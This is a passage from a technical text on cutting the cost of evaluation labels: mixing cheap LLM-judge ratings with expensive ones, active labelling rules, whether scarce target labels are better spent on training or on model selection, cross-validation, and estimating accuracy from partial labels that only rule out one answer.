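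The price ratio of 0.01 is realistic, since GPT-5.2 labels in the TikTok study cost about $0.001 each, roughly a hundredth of the human price. But the sentiment study estimates $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, about two thirds of the cost of three crowd workers. In the formula, every item gets a cheap rating, so the evaluator has to check separately whether cheap ratings are worth buying. With the values of $M$ and $V$ above, mixing cheap and expensive labels beats using expensive labels alone only if the price ratio is below 0.34.

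Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive an *active* rule, which uses the expensive rating more often where the cheap one is likely to be wrong. They tested it on comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, with repeated verdicts from a larger language model as the expensive rating and a small model's prediction as the cheap one. To estimate GPT-4's win rate with a typical error of 5 points, the active rule cost about 40% as much as using expensive ratings alone, or about 50% on a version of the data with only clearly easy and clearly hard comparisons. Since 100 expensive ratings are always enough for a 5-point error, the rule saves at most the price of about 60 ratings. The absolute saving is larger when the evaluator needs more precision.

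Those results used settings carried over from comparisons of other models. A new project often has no such data, and neither $M$ nor $V$ is known at the start. An alternative is to give the first 200 items an expensive rating, estimate the settings from those, and then switch to the rule. This gave smaller but consistent gains. However, 200 expensive ratings is a lot for a small evaluation, because that many labels are already enough to estimate an accuracy of 70% with a standard error of 3.2 points.

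The fixed rate is much less demanding than the active rule. In the example, labelling 10% of items instead of 5.6% raises the variance by only 4%. If $M$ turns out to be 0.10, keeping the 5.6% rate raises the variance by less than 3%. The serious risk is that the judge is much worse than expected. If $M$ were 0.25, the mix would have 39% more variance than expensive labels alone. A pilot of 50 labels would usually reveal a judge that bad. The fixed rate is sensible to start with, because the active rule was only slightly better on a question-answering task with human labels.

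*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) labels a whole dataset cheaply while keeping the share of wrong labels below a chosen limit. It sends each item to a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a person, depending on how uncertain the answer is. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, it cut the cost by 78.51% with an error limit of 5%. Such labels are less suitable for measuring accuracy, because if 5% of them are wrong, the measured accuracy can be off by up to 5 percentage points.

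### Testing or training

Developers can also use target labels to improve the model, but they rarely have enough for both purposes. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, compared the two uses on eight text datasets where most training labels came from crude automatic rules. They used a small set of correct labels either to select among models trained on the crude labels or to fine-tune a pre-trained language model.

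With fewer than 5 correct labels per class, selection gave better results than training. From about 10 to 20 per class, training was better on most of the classification tasks. For finding names in text, training overtook selection at 50 sentences on one dataset and 400 on another. Selection stopped improving at around 30 labels per class. With ten classes, 100 labels would therefore often have been more useful for training than for selection.

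But these examples came from the same distribution as the test data, and the evidence under distribution shift suggests the opposite. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in the Absence of Source Data* (2020), a method that adapted an image classifier without target labels did better than retraining the whole network on fewer than about 1,000 target labels, and better than retraining only the last layer on fewer than about 4,000. The classifier was small by today's standards, and modern pre-trained models probably need fewer labels.

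Results from Xiong and colleagues also support using labels for model selection. Models trained on a full set of labelled target scans averaged 87.5% balanced accuracy, only 3 points more than the best adapted models, which needed no target labels for training. The model chosen with the largest selection budget scored 5 points below the best adapted models, so better selection could have gained more than full target training did. Even small budgets require substantial labelling here, since 1% of one chest X-ray collection is more than 260 images.

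A third use is to judge which training examples are worth keeping. *CAVA* (2026) uses 2,000 correct labels to score a large pool of training images whose labels only rule out a class. On CIFAR-10, this gave 75.22% accuracy even with the weakest image features tested, higher than a network trained from scratch on the 2,000 images.

All these researchers could see which use of the labels was better because they had large labelled test sets. A developer who trains on every target label has none left to check whether the training helped. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) therefore divides the target labels into separate sets for training, selection and testing. A developer can reasonably set aside a random test sample first, sized for the decision at hand, and use the rest for training.

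If there are too few labels to split into separate training and test sets, *cross-validation* lets the developer use each label for both. With 200 labels, the developer splits them into five groups of 40, trains on four groups and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been the test set. The 200 test results estimate the accuracy of a model trained on 160 labels, which is usually slightly lower than that of the final model trained on all 200.

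### Labels that only rule out an answer

Some questions are too broad for any single expert. A cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what illness the patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure accuracy with such partial labels on questions with $K$ possible answers.

Suppose each partial label rules out one wrong answer, chosen at random from the $K-1$ wrong ones. A model that is right never gives the answer that the expert ruled out. A model that is wrong gives it with probability $1/(K-1)$. If $A$ is the accuracy and $q$ the share of examples on which the model avoids the ruled-out answer, then $1-q = (1-A)/(K-1)$, and so

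$$A = (K-1)q - (K-2).$$

With four possible answers, a model that avoids the ruled-out answer on 93 of 100 examples has an estimated accuracy of $3 \times 0.93 - 2 = 79\%$. The formula multiplies the random error in $q$ by 3, so partial labels are less precise than full ones. To match $n_o$ full labels, an evaluator needs

$$n_c = \left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right)n_o$$

partial ones. The table shows how many partial labels match one full label.

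| Possible answers | Accuracy 50% | Accuracy 80% | Accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 11.0 | 9.4 |

When a model is 80% accurate and chooses among four answers, partial labels save money only if each costs less than 29% of a full label. They are almost useless when there are many possible answers and the model is weak. In one test by Yin and colleagues, the model chose among 16 industries and was right about 22% of the time, so a full label was worth about 65 partial ones.

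Yin and colleagues make the ruled-out answer random by picking one of the $K$ answers at random for each example and asking the matching specialist whether it is correct. A "yes" gives a full label and a "no" gives a partial one. They average the estimates from the two kinds of label, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. At 80% accuracy with four answers, 100 such questions are worth about 46 full labels. On a set of medical exam questions, adding three partial labels for every full one reduced the standard error from 1.5 to 1.1 points. They generated these partial labels from known answers, so the experiment did not test how well real specialists would do.

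Someone who wants to measure only one model can learn more from the same specialists by asking whether the *model's* answer is correct. Each reply then shows whether the model was right, so 100 replies measure its accuracy as well as 100 full labels would. This approach has two drawbacks that random questions avoid. The specialists can guess what the model said, which may influence them, and their replies are less useful for evaluating other models.

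The random choice is essential. If specialists choose what to rule out, they will tend to pick the most obviously wrong answers, which the model would rarely give. In the extreme case, the model gives none of the ruled-out answers, and the formula puts its accuracy at 100% regardless of its true accuracy.
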